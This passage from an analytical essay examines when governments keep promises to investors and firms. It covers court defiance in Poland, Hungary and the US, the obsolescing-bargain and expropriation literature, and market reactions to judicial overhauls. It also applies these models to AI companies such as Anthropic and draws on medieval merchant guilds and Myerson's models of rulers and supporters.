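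Poland's Law and Justice party was more openly defiant. After taking office in 2015, its government refused to publish some rulings of the Constitutional Tribunal, which kept them from taking legal effect. In 2018 it lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, then backed down when the EU court intervened. In 2021 it disobeyed that court over a chamber for disciplining judges, and the court fined Poland €1 million a day.

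Hungary fits Stephenson's theory well, because Fidesz had little reason to fear losing office soon. Poland is harder to explain, because Law and Justice had won with under 38% of the vote and lost power in 2023. Under the theory, it should have wanted independent judges for its time in opposition. But the outgoing parliament had tried to fill two seats on the Tribunal before they were vacant, and a party that expects its rivals to take control of the courts anyway gains nothing by leaving them independent.

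### What do the indexes measure?

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks country experts to score, among other things, whether a government respects its constitution and complies with court rulings. According to the Pew Research Center, the United States scored 0.57 out of 1 on the institute's liberal democracy index for 2025, its lowest score since 1965. It had consistently scored 0.80 or more before 2017. The decline in checks and balances was particularly large. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls the overall fall the most dramatic in American history, though it describes elections as largely unaffected for now.

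The World Justice Project's *The United States Ranks 27 out of 143* (2025) reports a much smaller change. Its rule of law index combines surveys of households with surveys of lawyers and other experts. The US score fell by 2.8% in 2025, a year in which scores fell in 68% of countries. The United States ranked 36th on limits to government power, below its overall rank, and its score for whether judges restrain the executive also fell.

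The two indexes differ partly because they cover different things. The World Justice Project's overall score includes corruption, public order and regulation, which can stay the same while a president ignores judges. V-Dem's index gives more weight to limits on the executive but depends heavily on expert judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that experts may mark countries down because of general pessimism, since more objective signs, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little worldwide decline. This objection is weaker where there are court records to check.

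The indexes do pick up lasting damage. Hungary ranks 79th on the World Justice Project's index and is among the three lowest-scoring countries in its region. Its score fell again in 2025 while Poland's improved, according to eucrim's *WJP 2025 Index Shows Sharp Acceleration of Global Rule-of-Law Decline*. But an annual score comes too late for someone deciding this month whether to rely on a promise, and it doesn't show whether officials would obey a ruling in that person's case.

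### How often does the US government disobey judges?

Court records give more direct evidence. In *habeas corpus* cases, prisoners ask a judge to make the government justify holding them. For *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, Pompilio and Wittes (2026) searched court dockets for immigration cases since January 2025 in which a judge had found that the government violated an order. They used programs written with Anthropic's Claude, and people then checked every case. By early April they had found 300, most of them from a surge of immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

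| What the government did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Failed to file documents, or filed them late | 143 |
| Failed to release a detainee on time | 110 |
| Added conditions to a release without permission | 50 |
| Moved a detainee out of the district despite an order | 49 |
| Failed to return property | 49 |
| Failed to bring a detainee back to the court's district | 36 |
| Failed to hand over evidence | 33 |
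| Failed to hold a bond hearing | 30 |
| Deported someone despite an order | 8 |
| Misrepresented facts to the court | 5 |

Some cases appear in more than one row, and the table leaves out two categories with five cases or fewer. The violations range from filing a report an hour late to holding people for weeks after a judge ordered their release. In one Minnesota case, a judge issued an order at 10:06 a.m. barring the government from moving a man out of the state, and the government moved him at 2:10 p.m. that day.

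*1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reported in December that the count had risen to 1,444. Part of the increase must come from better searching, because Pompilio had found another 56 cases within four days of publishing the original list. The method can overcount, because Pompilio records a violation when it is unclear whether officials moved a detainee before or after the order (*Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). It can also undercount, because some violations never appeared on a docket and came to light only when the government admitted them.

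A count is also hard to interpret without a total to compare it with. Karp (2026), in *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift*, put the number of active immigration habeas cases at 13,184 on 2 February. The best evidence of a rate comes from New Jersey, where a judge ordered the government to list its own violations of court orders. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*, the government reported 52 violations across 547 cases, or about one for every ten. Another judge later called the list incomplete.

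One can reasonably argue that US courts can still check the government. ProPublica cited a Politico analysis in which more than 300 judges had ruled against the Trump administration's new detention policy and only 14 had upheld it. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges got the government to comply in almost all of the 300 cases they examined, usually by threatening contempt or fines. The government generally blamed administrative errors or poor communication, and its lawyers were clearly overworked. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He criticised the justices but stopped collecting those tariffs and imposed new ones under a different law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had said in September 2025 that the country was not in a constitutional crisis and had functioning courts.

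Courts are weakest at punishing disobedience. Two Minnesota judges had found the administration in civil contempt by the time the newsletter Wake Up To Politics covered the disputes, but most cases end once the government complies. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges in Minnesota had not used criminal contempt, and that in most cases nobody identified the officials responsible. In the earlier rule for when a government keeps its promise, q, the chance that it loses in court and obeys, is therefore high, but the penalty S is close to zero. Setting S to zero in the strong-courts example cuts the right side from 10.4 to 3.2, far below the temptation of 10. Late obedience still frees a detainee, but it does much less for someone whose private records an agency has already searched.

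Judges have also become less willing to take the government's word. They normally presume that officials have acted properly and for the reasons they give. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, by Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), documents government conduct since January 2025 that has led courts to stop extending this presumption. This is evidence that judges are still independent and that a norm they relied on is failing. Without the presumption, courts have to spend time checking facts they used to accept.

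Counts of disobedience can also mislead because a government that controls its judges has few orders to disobey. A count would have included Poland's unpublished rulings but missed most of what happened in Hungary. A high US count is therefore evidence both that officials are breaking orders and that judges are still willing to issue them and record the violations.

### Why did law firms settle when they could have won?

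In spring 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms, some of which had employed or represented his opponents. The orders directed agencies to suspend the firms' security clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and officials, and require government contractors to disclose any business with the firms. No law explicitly barred presidents from punishing firms for their choice of clients, and mainly an unwritten rule had kept them from doing so.

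Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Between May and June 2025, four district judges in Washington, two of them appointed by a Republican president, struck down the orders against all four firms. Each judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Perkins Coie had already won a temporary block on much of its order on 12 March, only six days after Trump signed it. The government appealed all four rulings.

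Nine other firms made deals. Trump issued an order against Paul Weiss on 14 March. The firm settled within a week by promising, among other terms, $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump then withdrew the order. Eight firms settled before he issued any order against them: Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman. Together the nine promised $940 million of free work.

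Paul Weiss settled after a judge had blocked much of a similar order, so doubts about the courts do not fully explain its choice. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that even a win in court would not have solved the main problem, which was that clients saw the firm as out of favour with the administration. Perkins Coie had told its judge that its fifteen largest clients all held or sought government work and brought in about a quarter of its revenue. Courts cannot make clients stay even when they strike down an order, so in the earlier rule for when a company holds firm, this loss belongs in K, the business lost by refusing.

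Karp said he had hoped the legal profession would support Paul Weiss, but that competitors had instead tried to take its clients and lawyers. This resembles Weingast's problem of a ruler who attacks one group while another profits. About 500 firms later signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the twenty with the highest revenue did.

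## What happens to investment when a state can take what it likes?

Paul Weiss feared losing clients and lawyers, who could leave at any time, whereas a mining company is vulnerable because it cannot move its mine when a government turns hostile. In 1971 the American economist Raymond Vernon described how this shifts power from investors to governments. Before a foreign company builds anything, it can choose among countries, and governments compete for it with low taxes and other favours. Once it has built, the government can demand more. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*, because the original terms go out of date after the company has invested.

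Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and will earn 150 after running costs. The government promises to take only 20 in tax, which leaves the company with 130, a profit of 30. Once the mine exists, the company could get only 30 by closing it and selling the equipment. It will keep digging as long as the government leaves it slightly more than 30, so the government can raise its take from 20 to almost 120. The company then loses nearly 70. If the company expects this, it won't build the mine, and the government won't get even the original 20.

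Governments with respected courts also change the terms after companies have invested. Britain's basic tax rate on North Sea oil rose from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, as Thomas and Worrall (1990) note in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. The increases were lawful, and soaring oil prices made them easier to defend. But a company that had drilled expecting to pay 45% could not move its wells elsewhere.

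### Why deals start small

Thomas and Worrall (1994) ask what deal a company and a government would make if no court could enforce it. In their model, the company decides each year how much to invest. The government can then seize all of that year's output, but if it does, the company never invests again.

In their example, good and bad years are equally likely. An investment of I yields 4√I in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Expected profit is 2√I − I, which is highest when I = 1. In a good year, the government leaves the output alone if

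t + δV ≥ 4√I

where t is what the company pays it that year, V is what the rest of the deal is worth to it from next year on, and δ is again the weight on the next period. With δ at 7/8, their formulas give the following path for the deal that suits the company best.

| Good year | Investment | Output the government could seize | Payment to the government | Value to it of the future deal (δV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
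| First | 0.26 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Second | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0 | 2.62 |
| Third | 0.71 | 3.37 | 0.25 | 3.11 |
| Fourth and later | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 3.11 |

The company starts with about a quarter of the efficient investment and adds more after each good year. The government gets nothing until the third good year, but it expects to receive just enough later to stop it from seizing the output now. Delaying the payments helps because money promised for a later year gives the government a reason not to seize the output in any year before then. The company's expected future returns fall as the government's rise, much as Vernon described, even though neither side has broken its word.

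In this example, investment reaches the efficient level only if δ is at least two-thirds. If the government is less patient than that, investment stays below the efficient level permanently. If both sides knew which year would be the last, the government would seize that year's output and the company would refuse to invest.

Some companies have deliberately invested in stages. The political scientist Theodore Moran found that chemical companies split up their investments, even though this was somewhat less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in 1981 and later resumed it in six separate stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

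### Which AI assets can a government hold hostage?

Vernon's model fits mines better than factories. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviewed decades of case studies and found that most bargains did not obsolesce. Manufacturers, especially in high technology, could keep a government dependent on them if they kept supplying new products and know-how. In Mexico's car industry, the government's bargaining power was greatest when foreign companies first wanted to enter, and it weakened once they had local suppliers and dealers who would lobby for them.

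Allies mattered even in mining. In 1971 Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott had built up partners at home and abroad with a stake in what happened to it, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no such allies in Chile and got no compensation.

Like a mine, a data centre has parts its owner cannot move, such as the building and the grid connection, but its chips are portable and go out of date within a few years. A government that seized the chips would hold an asset that was losing value, and would discourage investors from paying for the next generation. Thomas and Worrall's model of repeated investment therefore suits the chips better than Vernon's does.

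A state can more easily exploit a company's investment in security clearances and connections to government systems. A company may spend years getting staff cleared and making its model work on classified networks, and it can't sell that work to anyone else. The agencies come to depend on the company too, since replacing a model disrupts whatever they have built around it. But that dependence protects the company only if it has no close rivals. The Pentagon already had an agreement with xAI when it fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, and OpenAI and Google were close to putting their models on classified systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* (2026).

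Staff are much harder to seize, because they can resign. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and runs on, fall in between. A government with a copy could run the model without the company's help, but newer models would soon overtake it, and the government would need willing researchers to build a successor. How much this protects a company depends on what the government wants. An air force competing with China's may need the best model every year, while an older model may be enough for an agency that wants to search citizens' old emails.

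American AI companies also lack a protection that foreign investors often have. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, by Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells, argues that investment treaties now make it hard for governments to renegotiate contracts with foreign companies. An American company cannot use such a treaty against the US government, so it has to rely on domestic courts and political allies.

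### From seizure to quieter methods

Seventy-six developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up their property between 1960 and 1976. Thomas and Worrall, who cite these figures, put the firms' book value at 4.4% of all foreign-owned business in those countries. Open seizures then became rare. By the mid-1970s, governments had taken many of the most valuable mines and oilfields and learned to tax and regulate the rest.

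Foreign sanctions may have had little to do with the decline. Sri Lanka nationalised the facilities of some American oil companies in 1962, and the United States cut off aid the following year. The threat of losing aid could then no longer deter Sri Lanka, which took almost all the other oil distribution facilities.

*Creeping expropriation*, in which a state takes property or its value through regulation, fees or pressure, has largely replaced seizure. Argentina has used both methods. In 2012 it seized 51% of the oil company YPF, a stake worth about $10.5 billion, from its Spanish owner. It also restricted access to dollars, which forced companies to change money at a poor official rate. Graham, Johnston and Kingsley (2015), in *Even Constrained Governments Steal*, estimated that the currency rules brought in about $225 million a day. At that pace, the government would have collected the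 value of the YPF stake in about seven weeks, with far less publicity.

Political constraints seem to reduce open seizure. Li (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment*, studied expropriations in 63 developing countries from 1960 to 1990. Democracies expropriated less often than autocracies, and were most likely to expropriate when leaders faced few constraints and changed frequently. Autocrats were least likely to expropriate when they faced strong constraints and had long been in power. This fits the earlier rule about when governments keep promises, since a leader who expects to stay in office has more reason to care about later investment.

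Insurers also rate countries as safer when their leaders face strong constraints. Jensen, in *Measuring Risk*, used ratings from a Belgian export credit agency that scored countries from 1 (safest) to 7. Expropriation risk averaged 2.18 in democracies with strong constraints and 4.31 in undemocratic countries with weak ones. Rich countries are also safer, so Jensen controlled for income, growth and foreign aid. With those controls, raising constraints from the lowest level to the average made the safest rating about 18 percentage points more likely. He could not separate the effect of constraints from that of democracy, because the two usually go together.

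The evidence that political constraints protect investors is weaker for quieter methods, such as stopping them from taking their money out. Graham and colleagues used later ratings from the same insurer to follow developing countries over time. They estimated that expropriation risk falls by 0.61 standard deviations as political constraints rise, apparently from 0 to 1 on an index with that range. The risk of governments blocking withdrawals hardly changed (+0.04). The published version of their study, *Even Constrained Governments Take* (2018), reached the same conclusion. Jensen had found that constraints lowered both risks, but he compared different countries at a single time, and countries with strong constraints may be safer for other reasons.

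Ratings record what insurers expect, and insurers may assume that democracies are safe. Esberg and Perlman (2021), in *Covert Confiscation*, studied 628 actual expropriations in 89 countries between 1960 and 2006. They separated formal nationalisation from "covert" methods: forced sales, coerced renegotiation of contracts, and takeovers outside the law that the government tolerates. Among governments that expropriated, formal nationalisation was about 24% less likely at the third quartile of legislative constraints than at the first. Across all the countries and years studied, moving from no legislative constraints to the maximum was associated with 0.126 fewer nationalisations a year but only 0.025 fewer covert takings, and the decrease in covert takings could easily be due to chance. Covert takings are also easier to miss, so the real difference between the two decreases may be larger.

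Two other findings complicate the case for constraints. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* found that between 1990 and 2014, stronger protection for foreign investors was associated with *more* expropriation in countries seen as highly corrupt. *Institutions, Volatility and Investment*, which used data on Dutch investment abroad, suggests that constrained governments attract investors because their economies are more stable. If so, steadier growth may explain some of the investment that economists credit to secure property.

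These studies suggest that a company in a country with working courts should worry more about being coerced into renegotiating a contract than about seizure by force, because judges can block a seizure but may never hear a case about a coerced agreement.

### Equity stakes and revenue shares in the United States

In August 2025 President Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign over past investments in Chinese companies. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the US government almost 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion. Intel had expected to receive that money without giving up shares, because it came from grants the government had already awarded to the company.

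The same month, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government received 25%.

It is debatable whether any of this is creeping expropriation. Intel badly needed money, its board consented, and its share price rose on the news. Nvidia and AMD had no right to an export licence, and keeping 85% of the revenue was better than selling nothing. But as Esberg and Perlman argue about covert methods, consent is hard to interpret when one side can ruin the other. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the revenue-sharing deals were open to challenge, but the companies best placed to sue were those that wanted the licences.

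These deals make it harder to believe that the government will stick to the terms on which a company invested. But they are only weak evidence that it will take assets outright, since all three companies got something in return.

### Do markets punish attacks on courts?

If investors value judicial independence, asset prices should fall when a government attacks it. The best-studied recent case is Israel, where a new coalition announced a plan to weaken the judiciary on 4 January 2023. *The Short-Run Impact of the Judicial Overhaul on Israeli Financial Assets* (Spitzer, Ater and Raz, 2024) uses the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, to estimate what would have happened to Israeli assets without the plan. Israeli funds that invest abroad buy shekels when American shares rise and sell shekels when those shares fall, so the index had predicted the shekel's exchange rate closely. In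 2022 the standard deviation of the daily error was about 1.3%.

In late January 2023, as former central bank governors and hundreds of economists warned about the plan, the shekel became weaker than predicted from the index. By 8 September a dollar cost 3.84 shekels instead of the predicted 3.21, a gap of about 20%. An investor who had bought Israeli shares on election day in November 2022 had about 25% less by October 2023 than one who had bought American shares. These losses overlap because the share comparison is in dollars and so includes the weaker shekel.

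Other estimates of the effect on the shekel are smaller. A Bank of Israel study put it at about 10%, according to INSS's *The Israeli Economy in the Wake of the Judicial Reform*, while economists writing in The Forward cited an Israel Democracy Institute estimate of 15%. These estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise. Spitzer and colleagues assumed that the pattern of 2022 would have continued for nine more months, but a few giant technology companies drove much of the rise in American shares in 2023, and Tel Aviv's stock market had no equivalent. Measuring over shorter periods avoids this problem but captures only the effect of news that investors had not already expected. Katz (2023) reported in *Market volatility in reaction to judicial legislation* that the shekel fell 2.3% against a basket of currencies in the July week when parliament limited the Supreme Court's power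 to overturn unreasonable government decisions.

Israeli shares had more than recovered their losses by the end of 2025. Spitzer and colleagues think the main reason was Israel's improved military position, though the coalition's failure to carry out the whole plan may also have helped. By then, war had affected prices too much for anyone to isolate the effect of the courts.

The rating agency S&P unexpectedly cut Poland's credit rating in January 2016, citing damage to the independence of the country's institutions. The złoty fell by about 2% against the euro that day, but investors were also pulling out of emerging markets, and the government was introducing a new tax on banks. S&P restored the rating in October 2018, evidently giving more weight to Poland's strong economic growth than to the government's continuing fight with the EU over its treatment of the Supreme Court.

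Mexico's ruling coalition won by a landslide in June 2024, which probably gave it enough votes to amend the constitution so that voters would elect judges. On the next trading day, the peso fell about 4% against the dollar and the main share index fell about 6%. The plan to elect judges explains only part of these falls, because the same majority could also abolish independent regulators and weaken other checks on the government. The amendment on judges passed in September.

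Markets seem to react to attacks on courts, most clearly when the news is sudden, but the reaction did not stop any of these governments at the time. Israel's coalition passed its July law after six months of falling prices. It also faced huge street protests, so market pressure was probably only part of the reason it never enacted some parts of its plan.

### Did punishing Anthropic frighten investors?

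In early March 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, several commentators predicted that investors would become wary of American AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued that investment in AI depends on the assumption that governments honour contracts and don't expropriate assets. It expected companies to invest less and spend more on winning political favour. Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China* warned that the risk premium on American AI would start to look more like China's. It also said Anthropic faced "government-ordered destruction", because any business that worked with the Pentagon might drop it.

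Anthropic survived. Quartz put its annual revenue at about $20 billion and its valuation at $380 billion when the dispute began. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped*. OpenAI probably accounted for no more than about half of that, which would mean Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled. In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public under a structure that, Fortune reported, gives those shareholders almost no control. Anthropic would probably have offered investors more control if it had expected them to be frightened.

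This is weaker evidence about the risk premium, because fast growth can hide the premium. Under the pricing formula used earlier for English shares, D/(r + h), the company's value falls by 20% if fear of the government raises r + h from 10% to 12.5%. But if expected profits also double, its value rises by 60%, and the effect of the fear can't be seen from the total alone. A proper test would compare what investors pay for each dollar of expected profit at Anthropic and at similar companies that are on good terms with the government. This would be much easier if Anthropic's shares were publicly traded.

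R Street predicted that the costs would "accumulate in investments not made", which is harder to test because those don't show up in a funding round or share sale. Anthropic's growth does rule out a loss of confidence large enough to outweigh the demand for its models.

Investors may also have seen the dispute as Anthropic's problem rather than a danger to the whole industry. Quartz cited a Reuters report that some of Anthropic's backers were frustrated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for having "antagonized rather than cultivated" Pentagon officials. These backers also recognised that giving in could drive away staff and customers. If investors respond to retaliation by moving money from defiant companies to compliant ones, American AI as a whole need not become more expensive to fund. The government then loses little by retaliating, and a company that wants to keep its pledge faces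 pressure from its shareholders as well as the government.

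## How have promises been kept where courts were weak?

The ruler of a medieval European trading town could rob one foreign merchant and go on trading with the rest, much as a government today can single out one company. The victim could expect little help from home. Yet long-distance trade grew, so merchants must have had some reason to believe rulers who promised to protect them.

### Why one merchant's boycott fails

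In 1994 Weingast and the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom offered an explanation, which Greif later expanded in the book chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. A merchant cheated by a ruler can punish him by never returning, which deprives the ruler of the taxes the merchant would have paid. This works while merchants are scarce, but once trade has grown to its most valuable level, losing one merchant hardly affects the ruler's revenue.

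A hypothetical town shows the difficulty. Suppose that n merchants bring it trade worth n(20 − n) a year, which peaks at 100 with ten merchants. The town takes 20% of the trade in tax and spends half the tax protecting the merchants. If it leaves one unprotected, it saves his share of the cost this year but, from next year, loses the net tax on any trade that disappears with him. If the town values money a year away at 80% of money today (δ = 0.8), losing 1 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 4 today.

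| Merchants | Yearly trade | Saved by cheating one | Later loss if he alone leaves | Does the town cheat him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 9 | 99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | No |
| 8 | 96 | 1.2 | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 75 | 1.5 | 4.4 | No |

With ten merchants, the town gains by cheating one of them. Each of the other nine is then worth more to the town, so they are safe and have little reason to leave in sympathy. But if all ten would leave together, the town would lose 10 a year, worth 40 today, and even cheating all ten at once would save it only 10.

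A joint boycott is hard to sustain because the town can offer good terms to anyone who comes back. Up to nine merchants could believe such an offer, since with nine or fewer trading, each one's own threat to leave is enough to make the town keep its word. If nine returned, the boycott would cost the town no more than losing a single merchant. The merchants therefore need a way to stop one another from going back, as well as a way to learn that the town has cheated someone.

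A local office called the Kontor represented German merchants in Bruges. In 1280 they and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg because Bruges was mistreating them. Bruges reached an agreement with them after two years, but it kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards and ignored those it had made to the Germans. The Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges, so it could not stop other Germans from taking their place if they left.

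The German towns then began to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of all their trading posts abroad. A boycott of Bruges by the Germans alone succeeded in 1309. In 1358 Bruges tried to break another boycott by offering privileges to Cologne. But the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, had threatened to permanently expel any member that broke the boycott. Cologne refused the offer, and Bruges settled in 1360.

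Some boycotts worked with much less organisation. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on Jewish traders from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he dropped the increase after a year. Because he had cheated all of them at once, each trader knew about the breach and had a reason to join in.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that guilds needed to discipline their members. In their version of the model, guilds had to be able to limit their membership but did not have to punish members who broke a boycott. The threats against Bremen and Cologne suggest that the merchants thought discipline mattered, though they could have been wrong. On either account, a merchant's safety depended on belonging to the right group. The Hansa later used its strength to crush competing merchants.

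The law firms that President Trump threatened in 2025 were in much the same position as the Germans in 1280, because no organisation could punish competitors for trying to win Paul Weiss's clients. AI companies competing for the same government contracts have a similar reason to take a rival's place.

### Supporters who can remove the ruler

Rulers also make promises to the people who help them win power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who promises to reward the captains who fight for him. After winning, he doesn't need them again until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted to keep their rewards for himself.

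In Myerson's numerical example, ruling brings in 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side has 30 captains. A captain must expect 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the 30 captains cost 75. A leader who pays them keeps 15 a year and has an even chance of surviving each challenge. With future income discounted at 5% a year, his position is worth 100. If he pays nobody, his position is worth 360, because he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger overthrows him. The threat of desertion in the next battle is therefore too weak to make him pay, and captains who understand this won't fight for him in the first place.

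The promise becomes believable if the other captains would remove the leader at once for cheating one of them, which cuts the 360 to zero. Myerson concluded that an ambitious leader gains by gathering his supporters in a royal court or council that can bring him down. The supporters can learn there how he has treated each of them, and even one member's unexplained absence may alert the rest. If the captains never communicate, each can withdraw only his own support, and the leader has the same problem as the town that cheats its merchants one at a time.

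This protection fails when a ruler makes his supporters too afraid or suspicious of one another to act together, as Stalin did. Myerson considers such tyrants exceptional, because nobody who foresaw their rule would have helped them to power. He notes that the Soviet party elite gained more secure privileges after Stalin's death. But by then Stalin had ruled for about a quarter of a century, so his early supporters could not easily correct their mistake. The argument also assumes that a ruler needs many willing people in a crisis, which AI might change.

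In *Investment without democracy*, Gehlbach and Keefer (2011) applied similar reasoning to ruling parties. In their 2007 working paper's model, party members find out when the ruler takes another member's property, but outsiders know only about their own losses. Resisting is safe only if enough people do it together.

Suppose a party draws its members from 100 possible investors, more than 20 members are needed to resist a ruler safely, and a ruler who provokes resistance keeps only 40% of what he seizes. He can take the property of 20 members without provoking resistance. If the party has 50 members, taking from all of them would also leave him with 20 members' worth of property, so he gains nothing by taking more. If it has 60, taking from all of them would leave him with 24 members' worth, so he does. The party can therefore protect members only if it has no more than 50, and even at that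 size two in five lose their property.

Outsiders do worse than party members. They don't invest, because the ruler would take their property if they did. Their not investing also helps keep party members safe, since more investment would give the ruler more to seize and make it worth facing resistance. Party members therefore have a selfish reason to want others kept out of the party.

Gehlbach and Keefer argued that changes in the Chinese Communist Party after Mao allowed its leaders to make credible promises to members, who then helped drive the growth in investment. They also found more investment in autocracies with older ruling parties, and they treated a party's age as a sign that its rules were well established. This is weaker evidence, because a party is also likely to last longer when the economy is doing well.

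Party rules may not bind a dictator at all. In *Accessing the State*, Anne Meng argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. This fits Myerson's example, in which the captains must be able to remove the leader, not just meet and complain. Her argument is also a reason to check who controls the army, the police and the budget before trusting a party's rules.

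### Sharing profits and posting hostages

A ruler can also make a promise more believable by giving powerful people a share of what he has promised not to take. The standard case is Mexico during the rule of Porfirio Díaz (most of 1876 to 1911) and the revolution that followed. According to the review essay *It's Not Personal, It's Strictly Business*, Stephen Haber, Noel Maurer and Armando Razo wrote *The Politics of Property Rights* to explain why political instability had not caused economic stagnation there.

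Under an arrangement called *vertical political integration*, the government gave certain firms privileges that raised their profits, and some of the profits went to people whose support it needed. Seizing the firms would also have taken money from those people, who could retaliate. When the revolution removed Díaz, manufacturers formed coalitions with new partners, notably organised labour. The turmoil did little harm to the manufacturing sector's size and productivity growth, except between 1914 and 1917.

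A firm with no powerful partner had no such protection, and other Mexicans paid for the privileges through higher prices. Even a favoured firm was safe only while its partners could hurt the government. A government can keep this kind of promise to particular firms while taking whatever it likes from everyone else.

A more direct way to support a promise is to give a *hostage*, the word Williamson (1983) used in *Credible Commitments* for anything of value that someone puts at risk to back a promise. A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who may otherwise invent a breach to keep it. In merchant guilds, a member's exclusive trading rights in his home town served as this kind of hostage, because he could lose them if he broke a boycott.

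A deposit H that the government forfeits after any detected breach can replace the court's penalty in the earlier rule for when a government keeps its promise. If reputation has no effect, the promise holds when G ≤ pH. If the temptation G is 10 and the chance of detection p is 80%, the deposit must be at least 12.5. If secrecy cuts the chance of detection to 20%, the deposit must be at least 50.

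As part of the 1981 settlement that freed the American diplomats held in Tehran, Iran agreed to put $1 billion of its money in an account at a Dutch bank as security for American claims against it. An international tribunal would pay successful claimants from the account, and Iran would top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Unlike the goldsmiths who lent to Charles II, claimants who won could collect their money, because Iran had handed it over in advance. But Iran's promise to top up the account had no such security, and from late 1992 it let the balance stay below the agreed minimum.

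Hostages are hard to get from a government that can take back anything within its own borders. The holder must also be willing to keep or destroy the hostage after a breach. If doing so would start a wider conflict, the holder may prefer to return it. A promisor who expects this has little reason to keep the promise for the hostage's sake.

### Fair courts for business only

Some authoritarian governments let judges rule fairly in business disputes while keeping control of political cases. Wang, in *Tying the Autocrat's Hands*, argues that China's rulers do this when they need the cooperation of investors who can move valuable assets elsewhere but lack political connections. Investors with connections can ask an official for help, so they need an impartial judge less. Wang found that the rule of law was stronger in regions with many foreign investors and weaker where investors were mainly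 Chinese. Russell (2017), in a review of the book, compares Guangdong, where foreign firms pushed for better courts, with Jiangsu, a similar province with less foreign investment.

Demand for foreign business also seems to affect how Chinese judges decide cases. *Persistent Overhaul or a Quick Fix* found that courts favoured local parties less as trade losses increased, but that the quality of judging improved only in places that reformed comprehensively. Judges also became more likely to rule for foreign plaintiffs after trade shocks, particularly in cases from which other investors could learn about the courts. Foreign companies may welcome this, but a judge who favours foreigners to attract investment is not impartial. Judges also have less incentive to do so in cases that no investor will hear about.

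The government decides which disputes count as political, so it can withdraw this protection when it wants to. ChinaFile's *Beijing Is Weakening Hong Kong’s Rule of Law* calls such a system a "dual state", a term introduced by the German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel in 1941, and warns that investors can count on legal protection only while the regime tolerates it. Hong Kong's commercial courts had a strong international reputation, but in June 2021 the authorities used a national security law to freeze the assets of companies linked to *Apple Daily*, a newspaper critical of Beijing, which closed within days.

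Rulers have a reason to stop at partial reform. Myerson (2008) argued in *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* that political liberalisation makes investors less afraid of expropriation and so raises the government's revenue, but also increases the ruler's risk of losing power. Fair commercial courts bring in some of that revenue at less risk, while protecting dissidents would add to the risk and might bring in very little revenue.

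### Can insiders protect anyone else?

Many AI pledges are meant to protect people who have none of this leverage, such as citizens under surveillance or foreign civilians near an autonomous weapon. The company that supplies the AI may have considerable bargaining power, but it can use it to protect its own contract rather than these people.

Myerson suggested how insiders might come to protect outsiders. Supporters usually ignore a ruler's mistreatment of people they see as outsiders. But if he has regularly promised his supporters that he will obey a constitution, they may take any violation of it as a sign that he will cheat them too. A pledge not to spy on ordinary citizens would then be safer if generals, legislators and business leaders could find out about any spying and expected to be the next targets.

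Rights that rulers first granted to insiders have sometimes spread. According to Myerson, English common law grew from about 1160 because Henry II needed to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. More of the population later gained the same rights, and states have often widened political rights because they needed loyal soldiers. But insiders can gain by keeping their group small. In Myerson's example, competing leaders each recruit 30 captains, while captains who rule together and share the revenue equally settle on groups of only 18.

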